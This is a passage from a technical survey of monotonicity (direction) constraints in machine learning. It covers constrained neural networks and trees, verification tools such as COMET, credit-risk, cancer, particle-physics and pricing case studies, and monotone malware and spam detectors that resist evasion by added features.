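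Such a network is always convex in its inputs, so it cannot represent diminishing returns. Suppose true risk is 0 with no missed payments, 0.5 with one and 0.7 with two. A convex function's middle value can be at most the average of the outer two. The predictions with the smallest maximum error are therefore 0.075, 0.425 and 0.775, each off by 0.075. The limit also applies to undeclared inputs such as age, so the network can represent a risk that is lowest in middle age but not one that is highest then.

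Replacing ReLU with an S-shaped function such as tanh removes the restriction and keeps the guarantee, which is why Tan uses tanh. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) shows that ReLU also works if all the weights are non-positive instead of non-negative. Each layer then reverses the direction of the effect, so an even number of layers restores it. The reversals also make every other ReLU act as its mirror image, which curves the opposite way. The paper proves that four layers can approximate any monotone function as closely as desired, given enough neurons.

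An older design, the min-max network, groups linear functions whose slopes have fixed signs, takes the minimum of each group, and outputs the largest of those minimums. It can also approximate any monotone function in theory, but Liu and colleagues report that it does not work well in practice.

### Lattices

A lattice model is a table of values at the points of a grid, and it interpolates between them. Suppose two inputs run from 0 to 1 and the table has these values at the corners:

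| | Input B = 0 | Input B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input A = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Input A = 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

At the centre, the model predicts the average of the four corner values, 0.425. To make the prediction increase in A, training only has to enforce simple inequalities that keep each value in the lower row at least as high as the one above it. This is enough because interpolation preserves the order between the corners.

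With two grid points per input, the table needs 1,024 values for 10 inputs and more than a million for 20. Deep lattice networks instead combine many small tables with curves that first rescale each input. Liu and colleagues found that these networks still need many parameters to perform well.

### A bounded slope plus a straight line

Kitouni and colleagues start from a network g whose slope in each input is always between −λ and λ, for a λ that the analyst chooses. The limit on the slope is called a Lipschitz constant. They then add a straight line for each declared input:

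f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the declared inputs)

The slope of f in each declared input is between 0 and 2λ, so f never decreases when that input alone rises. If an input is declared to have a decreasing effect, the analyst reverses its sign first.

To bound g, the training procedure rescales the weights of each layer so that the layers together cannot magnify a change in an input by more than λ. Where f should be flat, g has to fall at the full rate λ, but a bounded ReLU network often can't do this because its neurons lose some of the slope at each layer. Kitouni and colleagues therefore use an activation called GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups and keeps their slopes intact. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) reports that this design can approximate any monotone function whose slope stays within the limit.

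The limit must apply to g's slope in each input separately. If it applied to the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the slope vector, f could not be flat in two declared inputs at once. That would require g to have a slope of −λ in both, which is a vector of length 1.41λ. The closest g could get is a slope of −0.71λ in both, which would leave f rising at 0.29λ in each.

This design limits how steep the fitted curve can be. If risk jumps by 0.5 over a range of 0.1 in some input, the slope there is 5, so λ has to be at least 2.5. A larger λ allows steeper curves everywhere, including ones that fit noise.

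Researchers built this design for the LHCb experiment at CERN, which has to decide within moments which particle collisions to store. Particles that travel unusually far before decaying are the most interesting, but most of the extreme distances in the training data came from background, such as collisions with the detector. An unconstrained network therefore learned to reject collisions with extreme distances. The researchers declared that a longer distance can never make the network less likely to keep a collision. This constraint reflects what physicists want to store, and it overrides a real pattern in the data.

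### Checking a network after training

Practitioners can also train an ordinary network, without restricting its design, and then try to prove that it is monotone. Liu and colleagues do this for ReLU networks. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and for any given on/off pattern the network is linear, with a fixed slope for each input. To prove that the output never falls as an input rises, it is enough to show that the smallest slope for that input, over all possible input values, is at least zero.

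For example, take f(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 3 × ReLU(x − 1) for x between 0 and 2. Below 1, only the first neuron is on and the slope is 2. Above 1, both are on and the slope is −1, so the check fails.

A network with 30 such neurons could have up to about a billion patterns, too many to list. Liu and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, and use standard software that rules out large blocks of patterns at once. Finding an exact answer becomes impractical with around 1,000 of these 0-or-1 variables. But the software can stop early and give a lower bound on the slope, and if that bound is zero or more, it still proves that the slope is never negative.

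For deeper networks, the method checks two layers at a time. If every pair is monotone, the whole network is too. A monotone network can still contain a pair that is not monotone, so the check can wrongly reject it.

At each training step, a penalty discourages negative slopes at 1,024 randomly chosen points. After training, the researchers check the network. If it fails, they increase the penalty and train again until it passes.

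Sivaraman and colleagues built COMET, a tool that uses an automated theorem prover to search for counterexamples, which are pairs of inputs where the output falls even though a declared input rises. On a data set of cars' fuel economy, up to half of an ordinary network's predictions conflicted with its prediction for some other value of a declared input, and on other data up to 98% did. Training therefore doesn't produce monotone networks by default, even where the real relationship is monotone.

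COMET can correct such a network at the moment of prediction. The upper envelope replaces each prediction with the highest one that the network gives for any equal or lower value of the declared input. The lower envelope uses the lowest prediction for any equal or higher value. Here are both for invented house prices, in thousands of dollars:

| Rooms | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 300 | 280 | 260 | 350 |
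| Upper envelope | 300 | 300 | 300 | 350 |
| Lower envelope | 260 | 260 | 260 | 350 |

The upper envelope is monotone whatever the network predicts. It takes the highest prediction among houses no larger than the given one, so moving to a larger house only adds candidates and the highest prediction cannot fall. With several declared inputs, COMET must search over all of them jointly, because correcting each one separately does not guarantee a monotone result.

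The search takes time, but much less than checking the whole network. On the fuel-economy data, correcting a prediction added a few seconds, while finding the worst counterexample pair anywhere took 48 minutes for a single input. The delay grows with the size of the network, so the method is unsuitable where predictions must be immediate.

During training, COMET also searches for counterexamples to the declared direction, adds them to the training data and trains the network again. This makes the network more likely to follow that direction but does not guarantee it, so Sivaraman and colleagues combine this training with the envelope.

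### Penalties

The simplest soft constraint is the penalty Liu and colleagues use, without their final proof. At each sampled point, the training procedure squares the slope if it is negative and counts it as zero otherwise, then averages the results. Slopes of 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 give a penalty of (0.01 + 0.16)/4 = 0.0425. A weight on the penalty determines how much accuracy the training procedure gives up to reduce it. The method works with any network, but the network's output can still slope the wrong way between the sampled points.

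Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, argue that such penalties lack a reference for what the correct trend looks like. Their method draws a straight line through the network's own predictions, plotted against the declared input. It then sorts the cases by prediction and compares each step between neighbours with the step along the line:

penalty = (1/N) × sum of max(0, step along the line − step in the prediction)²

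N is the number of cases in the batch.

As published, this formula does not enforce a direction. Suppose the declared input takes the values 0, 1 and 2 and the declaration is "increasing". If the network predicts 4, 2 and 0, it violates the declaration at every step, but the penalty is zero because the fitted line falls by the same amounts. Predictions of 0, 1 and 4 obey the declaration but incur a penalty of 1/3, because they rise by 1 and then 3 while the line rises by 2 per step.

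DIM therefore penalises departures from a straight line more than departures from the declared direction. It may still improve predictions, as Salim and colleagues report, but the improvement could come from shrinkage towards a line. The same doubt applies to sign restrictions in economics.

### Directions given in words

A practitioner can also state the direction in plain language. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, GPT-5, tools for building and editing a decision tree. The model examined the data, changed the tree and tested the result in up to 20 rounds, for at most $0.30 per tree. When the prompt listed which inputs should raise or lower the outcome, the finished trees mostly matched those directions.

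To measure compliance, the researchers varied one declared input in individual cases and counted the cases with at least one violation. Their index is the number of cases without violations minus the number with them, divided by the total. It is 1 if no case has a violation and 0 if half do.

| Data set | Ordinary decision tree | GPT-5 with directions | Constrained LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
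| COMPAS | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blog feedback | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Loan default | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An index of 0.99 means violations in about one case in 200. LightGBM rules out violations by construction, while a score of 1.00 for GPT-5 means only that the test found none. But because the final product is a single tree with a limited number of leaves, a program could compare every pair of leaves to prove that the soft constraint holds. This is much harder for a large neural network.

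### Keeping a direction over a sequence

Many risk scores depend on a history, such as a customer's balance each month. A strict declaration requires that a higher balance in any month never lowers the score. Ordinary recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, can easily violate this because small reversals accumulate from step to step.

Tan's score carries forward only two numbers. One is a decaying total e, which gives recent months more weight, and the other is a running maximum m:

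eₜ = α × eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ), with α between 0 and 1

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

Here xₜ is the balance in month t, and g₁ and g₂ are non-decreasing functions that the network learns. The final score is F(e, m), which never falls when e or m rises.

Suppose α = 0.5, the balances are untransformed, and the score is e + m/2. For balances of 2, 6 and 1, e goes from 2 to 7 to 4.5 and the maximum, m, is 6, so the score is 7.5. If the first balance had been 4, e would end at 5 and the score would be 8.

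The proof is by induction over the months. It compares two histories that start from the same e, where every balance in the second is at least as high as in the first. If e is at least as high in the second history after some month, it is also at least as high after the next, because multiplying by the positive number α and adding g₁ of the balance both preserve the order. The same argument works for m, since the maximum of two numbers cannot fall when either rises. F then preserves the order.

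The guarantee still holds under dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to gauge its uncertainty, because a non-negative weight set to zero is still non-negative. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) also lets economic conditions change the decay rate α in whatever way fits the data. The proof still works because it compares two histories with the same economic conditions, and therefore the same α in every month.

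Lenders can get the same guarantee without a recurrent network by summarising each history with measures that never fall when a balance rises, such as the average or maximum over the past year, and feeding these into constrained trees. Unlike this approach, Tan's network learns the decay rate and the transformations from the data.

In tests on artificial data, Tan measured how well the recurrent design could reproduce standard summaries, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match. The design scored above 0.996 on decaying averages, 0.924 on the longest unbroken run of high balances, 0.829 on the lowest balance, and 0.628 on an average over only the early months. Adding the missing summary, which is monotone in each case, to the model as a separate component fixed each failure.

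No such repair is possible for information that is not monotone, such as whether a balance is rising. Suppose one customer's balance has fallen from 80 to 50 to 20, and another's has grown from 10 to 15 to 20. The first customer's balance was at least as high in every month, so the declaration forces the model to give that customer at least as high a risk score. A lender might well think the second customer is riskier. Tan accepts that trends and the time since the last missed payment help to predict default, but excludes them so that customers can never improve their score by owing more.

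## Do constrained models hold up better with little data or changed conditions?

On new data from the same source, direction constraints usually reduce accuracy slightly or leave it unchanged, and they rarely improve it. Some studies report gains when there are few observations, but smoothing and the declared direction could explain most of these gains equally well. In simulations where conditions change, constrained models have done better than unconstrained ones. In the most demanding real-world test, models trained on boom-time mortgages were tested on the 2008 crisis, but all of them were constrained, so the results can't show what the constraints added.

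### New cases from the same source

Petr Koklev's *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* tests how much predictive performance credit-scoring models lose when they are constrained. He used five public data sets on loan defaults and bankruptcies and three programs that build boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), for 15 comparisons. In each one he trained the same program on the same cases with and without declared directions, and tuned both versions over the same grid of up to 625 settings. He declared a direction only where economic reasoning and earlier research clearly supported one.

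Koklev defines the "price of monotonicity" as the percentage by which a performance measure worsens under constraints. He used the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). The table shows the price of monotonicity averaged over the three programs.

| Data set | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss in AUC | Loss in Brier score |
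|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (US online loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Constraints clearly worsened the AUC in 10 of the 15 comparisons and clearly improved it in none. The only clear improvement was a 0.2% better Brier score for CatBoost on the Lending Club loans. The percentage changes in AUC understate the losses, because random guessing already scores 0.5. If an unconstrained model scored 0.90, a 2.4% loss would lower its AUC to 0.878 and remove about 5% of its advantage over guessing.

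The Polish data stand out. A model can rank the firms almost as well as before and still give much worse probabilities, which matters to a bank that uses them to set interest rates or reserves. A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell by 14% to 16%. It is higher when a model flags bankrupt firms without flagging many healthy ones, which is hard when fewer than 5% go bankrupt.

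Koklev suggests that the loss from constraints depends on the number of constrained inputs relative to the number of cases. His own data support this only weakly, since the Polish and German data both have about one constrained input per 180 training cases, yet the German loss was close to zero. The German estimate is rough because there were only 300 test cases, but for two of the three programs the 95% interval excludes a loss as large as 2%.

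The software may partly explain this, because XGBoost's limits on later splits are stricter than the declarations require, and they affect more splits when there are 41 declared inputs. But CatBoost enforces directions differently and had a similar loss. Some of the declarations may also have been wrong, which is an easy mistake to make with financial ratios. A firm with debts of 100 and equity of 20 has a debt-to-equity ratio of 5. If losses push its equity down to −20, the ratio becomes −5, and a model that must treat lower debt ratios as safer would rate the firm as very safe.

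Koklev split four of the five data sets at random, so the test cases came from the same period as the training cases. For the fifth, Lending Club, Koklev trained on loans issued from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. The constrained model again performed about as well as the unconstrained one, which suggests that the constraints neither helped nor hurt over a gap of a few years. This was a mild test, since the 2017 and 2018 loans did not face anything like the 2008 crisis.

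Lenders that require a direction for every input may lose more accuracy by dropping inputs than by constraining the rest. Tan tested this on 458,913 American Express customers, using the scoring metric from a public forecasting contest. A model with 188 unconstrained inputs scored 0.783. Keeping only the 87 inputs with a clear direction, and constraining them all, lowered the score by about 0.014. Reducing the inputs to 15 constrained summaries lowered it by about 0.090. The constrained models never moved against a declared direction, while the unconstrained model did so in 9% to 15% of the tests that raised one input.

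A larger model can sometimes recover the accuracy lost to the constraint. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) tests networks that learn a separate curve for each connection. On four data sets, the ordinary network's accuracy fell between that of a monotone network with the same number of internal features and that of one with twice as many. On one of these, a set of telescope readings, the ordinary and monotone networks were equally accurate at the same size.

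### A handful of observations

Constraints should help most when data are scarce, because chance then often produces a pattern that runs the wrong way. In an invented example, 30% of low-debt borrowers and 50% of high-debt borrowers default, and a lender has seen three of each. There is a 17% chance that more low-debt than high-debt borrowers in this sample defaulted. If two of the low-debt borrowers and one of the high-debt borrowers defaulted, the raw estimates are 67% and 33%. If the lender has declared that debt raises risk, the best estimates that respect this constraint are 50% for both groups. With 100 borrowers in each group, the chance of a reversed sample falls below 0.2%, so the constraint would almost never change the estimates.

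In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2012, first presented in 2005), Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich built declared directions into Bayesian networks, which are models that link variables through tables of probabilities. They wrote the directions as inequalities between table entries, as in the borrower example. These constraints improved accuracy, particularly with fewer than ten training examples.

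The evidence for data sets of a few hundred cases is mixed. On Koklev's German data, which had 700 training cases, constraints produced no clear gain or loss in any of the three programs. Sivaraman and colleagues found gains for COMET, their tool that searches a neural network for counterexamples and retrains on them. They tried it on three small data sets and a large one. The table gives the average squared error on two of the small ones. For these, they declared that cars use more fuel if they are heavier, more powerful or have larger engines, and that houses cost less where crime is higher.

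| Method | Fuel economy | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 9.33 | 14.37 |
| Min-max network | 10.14 | 25.89 |
| Deep lattice network | 13.34 | 12.06 |
| COMET | 8.81 | 11.07 |

With the same declared directions, one method cut the error on house prices by 23% and another raised it by 80%, so the choice of method mattered more than the decision to constrain. On the other small set, which covers heart disease, accuracy rose from 85% to 86% or 87%. On the large set, a census sample, it stayed at 84%. Errors varied by 2 or 3 points between the three random splits, about as much as COMET's gain on house prices.

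Most of that gain came from the retraining, with very little from the guarantee. Correcting the original network's predictions to match the declared direction for crime lowered the error only from 14.37 to 14.02. During retraining, COMET replaces the recorded outcome of a training case with the average of the predictions for that case and its two worst counterexamples. This smooths the data as well as teaching the network the direction. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't test the same amount of smoothing without a direction, or with the opposite one.

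Salim and colleagues also present their penalty, DIM, as a remedy for overfitting, though their data sets are not small. One has 5,000 simulated cases and the other has ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of Chicago districts. They report that the penalty cut squared error by up to 20% on the simulated data and 36% on the Chicago data. However, they tried five penalty weights for each combination of network and input and reported the best. If the runs differed only by chance, at least one of the five would still beat the unpenalised run five times out of six.

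The full Chicago results look a lot like chance. For the simplest network and the number of commuters, a penalty weight of 0.2 lowered the squared error by 15% and a weight of 0.4 raised it by 45%. Across four networks and the four commuting and employment inputs, 15 of the 32 results at these two weights were worse than with no penalty. Even the selected runs often had larger average absolute errors than the unpenalised ones. The penalty also favours straight lines more than the declared direction, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of declaring a direction.

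### When the data point the wrong way

A wrong-way pattern can come from noise, or it can be real in the data but not hold elsewhere. A model of bladder cancer recurrence seems to have learned both kinds. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) reports on boosted trees trained on 50 different subsets of one group of patients. The researchers made one clinical feature worse and checked whether each model's predicted risk fell. Raising the tumour stage by one level lowered the predicted risk in 74% of cases, by as much as 22 percentage points. Across seven features, predictions moved the wrong way in 47.5% of tests with the unconstrained trees and in none with the constrained trees.

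The number of tumours had the expected effect in the raw data, but the unconstrained trees still reversed it in 20% of the tests. These reversals look like noise, which a constraint removes at little risk. But for carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive early cancer, a simple logistic regression also gave the wrong sign in all 50 subsets. Patients who had it therefore did relapse less often in these data, other things equal, possibly because doctors treat them more intensively.

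If so, an unconstrained model could predict well for patients who get the same treatment and badly where treatment differs. A constrained model would give up accuracy in the hospital that supplied the training data for a direction that is more likely to hold in a hospital with different treatment. A random split of one hospital's patients can measure only the lost accuracy, so measuring the benefit requires a test on patients treated under other conditions.

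### Inputs beyond the training range

Tan simulated customers' monthly balances, with a risk of default that rises with the balance, and trained one constrained and two unconstrained networks on the data. Tan then changed the balances in the test data but left the outcomes as they were. The constrained network was the recurrent design that keeps a decaying total and a running maximum. The unconstrained ones were a basic recurrent network and an LSTM, a more elaborate version that learns which past information to keep. The table gives their AUCs.

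| Test data | Constrained | LSTM | Basic recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.8535 | 0.8531 | 0.8519 |
| Largest balances inflated | 0.8225 | 0.8064 | 0.7806 |
| All balances multiplied by 8 | 0.8147 | 0.7996 | 0.7363 |

All three networks did equally well on ordinary data. When every balance was eight times as high, the constrained network's performance fell by 0.039, the LSTM's by 0.054 and the basic network's by 0.116. The training data contained no balances that large, so it did not determine which way the unconstrained networks' output should go. These networks violated the declared direction about 1,200 to 1,300 times in the ordinary tests and an average of about 3,400 times in each of the 15 changed conditions.

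These conditions favour the constraint because risk in the simulation truly rises with the balance, and multiplying everyone's balance by eight doesn't change who owes the most. When Tan instead tripled the balances of a random half of the customers, all the models dropped to between 0.767 and 0.775, because some safe customers now appeared to owe more than risky ones. The design of the network also matters. A simpler monotone network, which saw only summaries such as each customer's highest balance, stayed at 0.843 however much Tan scaled the balances, and so overtook the constrained recurrent network. The shift test did not include an unconstrained version of the simpler network, so it can't isolate the effect of the constraint on that network.

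Missing data did not change the ranking of constrained and unconstrained networks. Tan deleted up to 30% of the balances at random, or up to eight months in a row, and filled the gaps in three ways. The constrained network did not lose noticeably more accuracy than an unconstrained one in any of the 54 comparisons.

Kitouni and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a single input. They drew noisy points from a curve that always rises and left out the points at the upper end. Beyond the data, the unconstrained networks continued the trend of the last one or two points, up or down, while the constrained networks kept rising even when the last few points fell. The constrained networks' design also limits the slope, which probably explains part of the result.

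Soft constraints offer less protection here, because training applies the penalty at points like those in the training data. As *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* points out, the direction may not hold elsewhere. Constrained trees keep the direction everywhere, but their predictions stay flat above the highest split because every larger value falls into the same leaf. A flat prediction satisfies the declared direction but is not always useful. In Tan's simulations, tree models gave many extreme customers the same score and could no longer rank them.

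### From boom to crisis

Tan's study of US mortgages tests models on a real and very large shift. It uses data from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. Each model uses a loan's first twelve months of data to predict whether the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind in the next two years. This happened with 1.3% of loans made in 2004 and 9.8% of those made in 2007. Tan trained the models on loans from 2004 and 2005 and tested them on loans from 2007 to 2009.

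The baseline was a set of constrained boosted trees whose inputs included the borrower's credit score and six summaries of the payment history. It had an AUC of 0.857 on the crisis loans, against 0.885 when Tan trained and tested on a random mix of loans from 2004 to 2010. Tan then added several versions of learned payment-history features, and the table shows how each changed the AUC.

| Addition to the baseline | Crisis loans | Random mix |
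|---|---|---|
| Monotone recurrent features | −0.001 to +0.002 | 0.000 to +0.001 |
| The same, conditioned on unemployment and house prices | +0.015 to +0.021 | +0.014 |
| Unemployment and house prices as ordinary inputs | −0.002 | +0.017 |
| Recurrent features conditioned on the date | −0.046 to −0.021 | +0.013 to +0.015 |

The recurrent features alone gave no reliable improvement in the crisis. The conditioned version helped every time, even though unemployment had stayed between 4.4% and 5.6% in the training years and reached 10% in the test. In that version, economic conditions determine how quickly old payment trouble loses weight and how much weight new trouble gets.

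The three ways of giving the model information about the economy or the date look almost equally good on the random mix, and only the crisis test separates them. The date does badly there because the model learned a trend from two boom years and extended it, while actual risk peaked among the 2007 loans and then fell. The ordinary inputs do badly because the trees learned rules for levels of unemployment that no longer applied.

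Most of the gain came from ranking loans from different years against each other, and Tan found no clear improvement in ranking borrowers within a year. For example, suppose a 2007 borrower who defaulted scored 0.4 and one who repaid scored 0.2, while in 2009 the defaulter scored 0.7 and the borrower who repaid scored 0.5. The 2007 defaulter ranks below the 2009 borrower who repaid, so the AUC is 0.75. If the model learns that 2007 loans were riskier than they looked and adds 0.2 to their scores, the AUC rises to 1, although the order within each year stays the same.

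Tan fixed the design in advance and repeated the test on loans from Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's competitor. The gain was smaller, at 0.006 to 0.013, but it appeared in all five runs with different random starting points, so the result held for other borrowers in the same crisis. For the pandemic years, the conditioned features added 0.004 to 0.005 on Fannie Mae's loans and showed no clear gain on Freddie Mac's. Defaults did not surge in those years, and payment relief changed how lenders recorded late payments.

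The study therefore shows that a monotone model can adapt to a crisis if it has the right information about the economy. It doesn't show that monotonicity helped, because Tan trained every model in the comparison under declared directions. Tan left some effects unconstrained, including those of the economic series and, inside the payment summaries, of a measure of how much each history fluctuates. To isolate the constraint's effect, Tan would have had to train the baseline again without declared directions and test both versions on the crisis loans.

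### Particles that live too long

The particle-physics application compares constrained and unconstrained models on the same task, choosing which collisions the LHCb experiment should store. The physicists look for particles containing beauty or charm quarks, which travel about a centimetre before they decay. Kitouni and colleagues trained an unconstrained network, constrained boosted trees, and their own monotone network with a bounded slope, all on simulated collisions.

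Efficiency is the share of the wanted decays that a model keeps. The unconstrained network had the highest overall efficiency, but it kept a smaller share of longer-lived particles, because few of the wanted particles in the training data lived longer than about ten trillionths of a second. The constrained models lost a few per cent of overall efficiency but kept a nearly constant share of particles at all but the shortest lifetimes.

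The constraint therefore made the classifier slightly worse by the usual measure. The physicists accepted the loss to keep the longest-lived particles, partly because some theories of dark matter predict new particles with unusually long lifetimes. No test set can contain undiscovered particles, so the claim that the constrained model would catch them depends on the guarantee and on the assumption that they would otherwise resemble the known ones.

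The constrained trees' output changes in steps, so the efficiency jumps at certain momenta, which complicates later measurements. The monotone network's output is smooth, and it ran four times faster than the previous selection program. LHCb chose the network as the main selection algorithm for its current period of data-taking.

### Prices that a shop has never charged

A retailer planning a sale changes the conditions itself, and needs to predict how many items it would sell at prices it has not tried. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023) describes the model that Zalando, the German online fashion retailer, has used every week since 2019. It is a transformer, a neural network that weighs all parts of a sequence against each other. The model's predicted demand never falls as the discount deepens.

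The direction of the price effect matters because a pricing program picks the price with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick prices where the forecast is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop sells 100 shirts at €40 and would sell 80 at €45, so raising the price would cut revenue from €4,000 to €3,600. If an unconstrained model wrongly predicts 104 sales at €45, predicted revenue is €4,680 and the program raises the price. A model constrained so that sales can't rise with price could still predict 100 sales, or €4,500, and the program would make the same mistake. The forecaster therefore also needs a good estimate of how strongly demand reacts to price.

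Zalando's researchers treat that as a causal question. At the end of the 2023 paper, they write that their main interest is forecasting what would happen at other prices, and that research on this is in its infancy. The paper reports that the model is competitive with other methods, but the comparison covers the whole design, not the price rule alone. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) cites a Zalando study of double machine learning. This method first predicts both price and demand from everything else the retailer knows, then estimates the price effect from the parts it could not predict.

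Time-series foundation models are large models trained on many thousands of series, which can then forecast a new one without further training. Recent ones accept planned prices as an input, so a retailer can compare forecasts under two price plans, but no one has declared in advance that a higher price lowers sales. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model has learned this. It uses 156 weeks of cracker and cereal sales at Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain, raises a product's price by 10% in the input, and counts how often the predicted sales fall. The test can check the direction of the response but not its size, because the actual sales at the higher price are unknown.

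*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested four such models, Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5, on simulated data where the true response is known. It concluded that they forecast associations, not the effects of a deliberate change. If a shop always cuts its prices before holidays, sales rise partly because of the holiday, but a model given only this history will attribute the whole increase to the price cut. Chronos-2 exaggerated effects in this way. Adding the holiday dates as an input solved the problem in a simple regression, but three of the foundation models still failed, each in a different way.

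The researchers removed most of the error with extra training on a few thousand artificial series in which they had deliberately changed an input. Error also fell on kinds of series that the extra training had not covered. Such training teaches a model the size of an effect as well as its direction, while a monotonicity constraint sets only the direction. Like a penalty, though, it doesn't guarantee the right direction for any particular product or price.

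## Do direction constraints make a model harder to manipulate?

Direction constraints can completely block one kind of manipulation, in which someone adds harmless-looking material to disguise something harmful, but they do little against other kinds. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where the constraint has lowered detectors' performance scores by anywhere from almost nothing to about two thirds.

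### The one-sided guarantee

Suppose a message filter adds up a weight for each feature a message contains and blocks any message that scores 4 or more. An unconstrained filter might give a weight of 3 to asking for a password, 2 to linking to a new website and −4 to mentioning an earlier order, because genuine shops often mention one. A constrained filter can't use negative weights, so it gives mentioning an earlier order a weight of 0.

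| Message | Asks for password | Links to new site | Mentions order | Unconstrained score | Constrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | No | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless feature added | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Link removed | Yes | No | No | 3 | 3 |

The added feature gets the message past the unconstrained filter but not the constrained one. In general, if adding one feature can never lower the score, adding more can't either, even if the manipulator knows every weight.

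The guarantee is one-sided because additions can still make a harmless message look harmful. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) argues that this matters little for malicious software (malware), because attackers want malware to pass as harmless and few people gain from getting a harmless program blocked.

The guarantee also holds only if the manipulator can add features but not remove them. In the last row of the table, removing the link gets the message past both filters. Replacing a suspicious feature with an equivalent one that the filter doesn't recognise works the same way, because it removes the original.

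A manipulator can lower some features without removing anything. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) give proportions as an example in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. If 10 of a message's 100 words are suspicious, adding 100 harmless words cuts the suspicious share from 10% to 5%. Adding harmless words can therefore help a message evade a filter that uses the share, but not one that uses the count.

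### Directions based on what a manipulator can do

Incer and colleagues first sorted the features of Windows programs by how easily an attacker could change them. They kept features that are hard to change or easy to change in only one direction, and dropped those that are easy to change both ways. For instance, anyone can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program, but few can obtain one for malware. They therefore coded the feature as "not signed by this company", so that removing the signature raises the malware score.

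They also merged features that an attacker could swap for one another, so a swap leaves the merged feature unchanged. They kept eight of an earlier detector's 13 feature categories, and the number of features fell from about 200,000 to 100,000.

These declarations describe what a manipulator can do more than what causes an outcome. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) give an example involving spam accounts on Twitter. They looked at 6,125 posts offering accounts for sale on an underground forum, where names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average and longer ones $298. They then declared that a longer name must never lower the spam score. Under this rule, a spammer who wants to lower the score by changing the name has to pay for a short one, even though nobody thinks long names cause spam.

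### The cost of the first monotone detectors

Incer and colleagues tested their approach on 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless programs. The monotone detector caught 61.9% and wrongly flagged 1.0%.

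They call the gap of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It combines the loss from dropping features with the loss from the constraint, and they did not train an unconstrained detector on the reduced features to separate the two. They also did not attack the monotone detector. Its resistance follows from the guarantee, so it depends on whether they correctly judged which features attackers can't remove.

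They also tried flagging a program if either detector flagged it, with both set more strictly to keep false alarms near 1%. This hybrid caught 73% of the malware, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56%, and an attacker could not evade it by making the easy changes. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so that share had no such protection. A defender can therefore get a partial guarantee with very little loss in detection.

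The guarantee does not cover new kinds of malware. The monotone detector trained in March 2013 caught 57% of malware at the time and 44% in June 2014, while its false alarms rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. Microsoft, explaining the approach a year after the Berkeley paper, said an attacker could still evade a monotone model, but only by removing malicious features.

### Features that can move both ways

Monotonicity gives no protection when a manipulator can cheaply raise or lower a feature. Chen and colleagues added other rules for such features. One limits how far changing a cheap feature can move the score. Another requires that if the model rates an account as at least 98% likely to be malicious, changing any single cheap feature can't get the account classified as benign.

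Like COMET, their training procedure searches for pairs of inputs that break a rule and retrains the model to correct them. But their procedure does this after adding each decision tree, and continues until a solver proves that no such pair exists, so the rules hold for every possible input.

On 4,000 test accounts, an ordinary XGBoost model caught 87.0% of the spammers with 2.3% false alarms. XGBoost with six of the 15 inputs constrained to one direction caught 86.7% with 2.7% false alarms, so the direction constraints alone made detection only slightly worse. A model that satisfied all five of the researchers' rules caught 81.6% with 2.4% false alarms. On this data set, training took 29 hours for a typical model that satisfied the rules and about a minute for the ordinary one.

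The direction constraints reduced performance much less here than in the malware study, partly because Chen and colleagues dropped no inputs and left nine unconstrained. Their monotone XGBoost model also gave a much narrower guarantee. It failed the checks for all four other rules, so cheap changes to the remaining inputs could still change its score a lot.

### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

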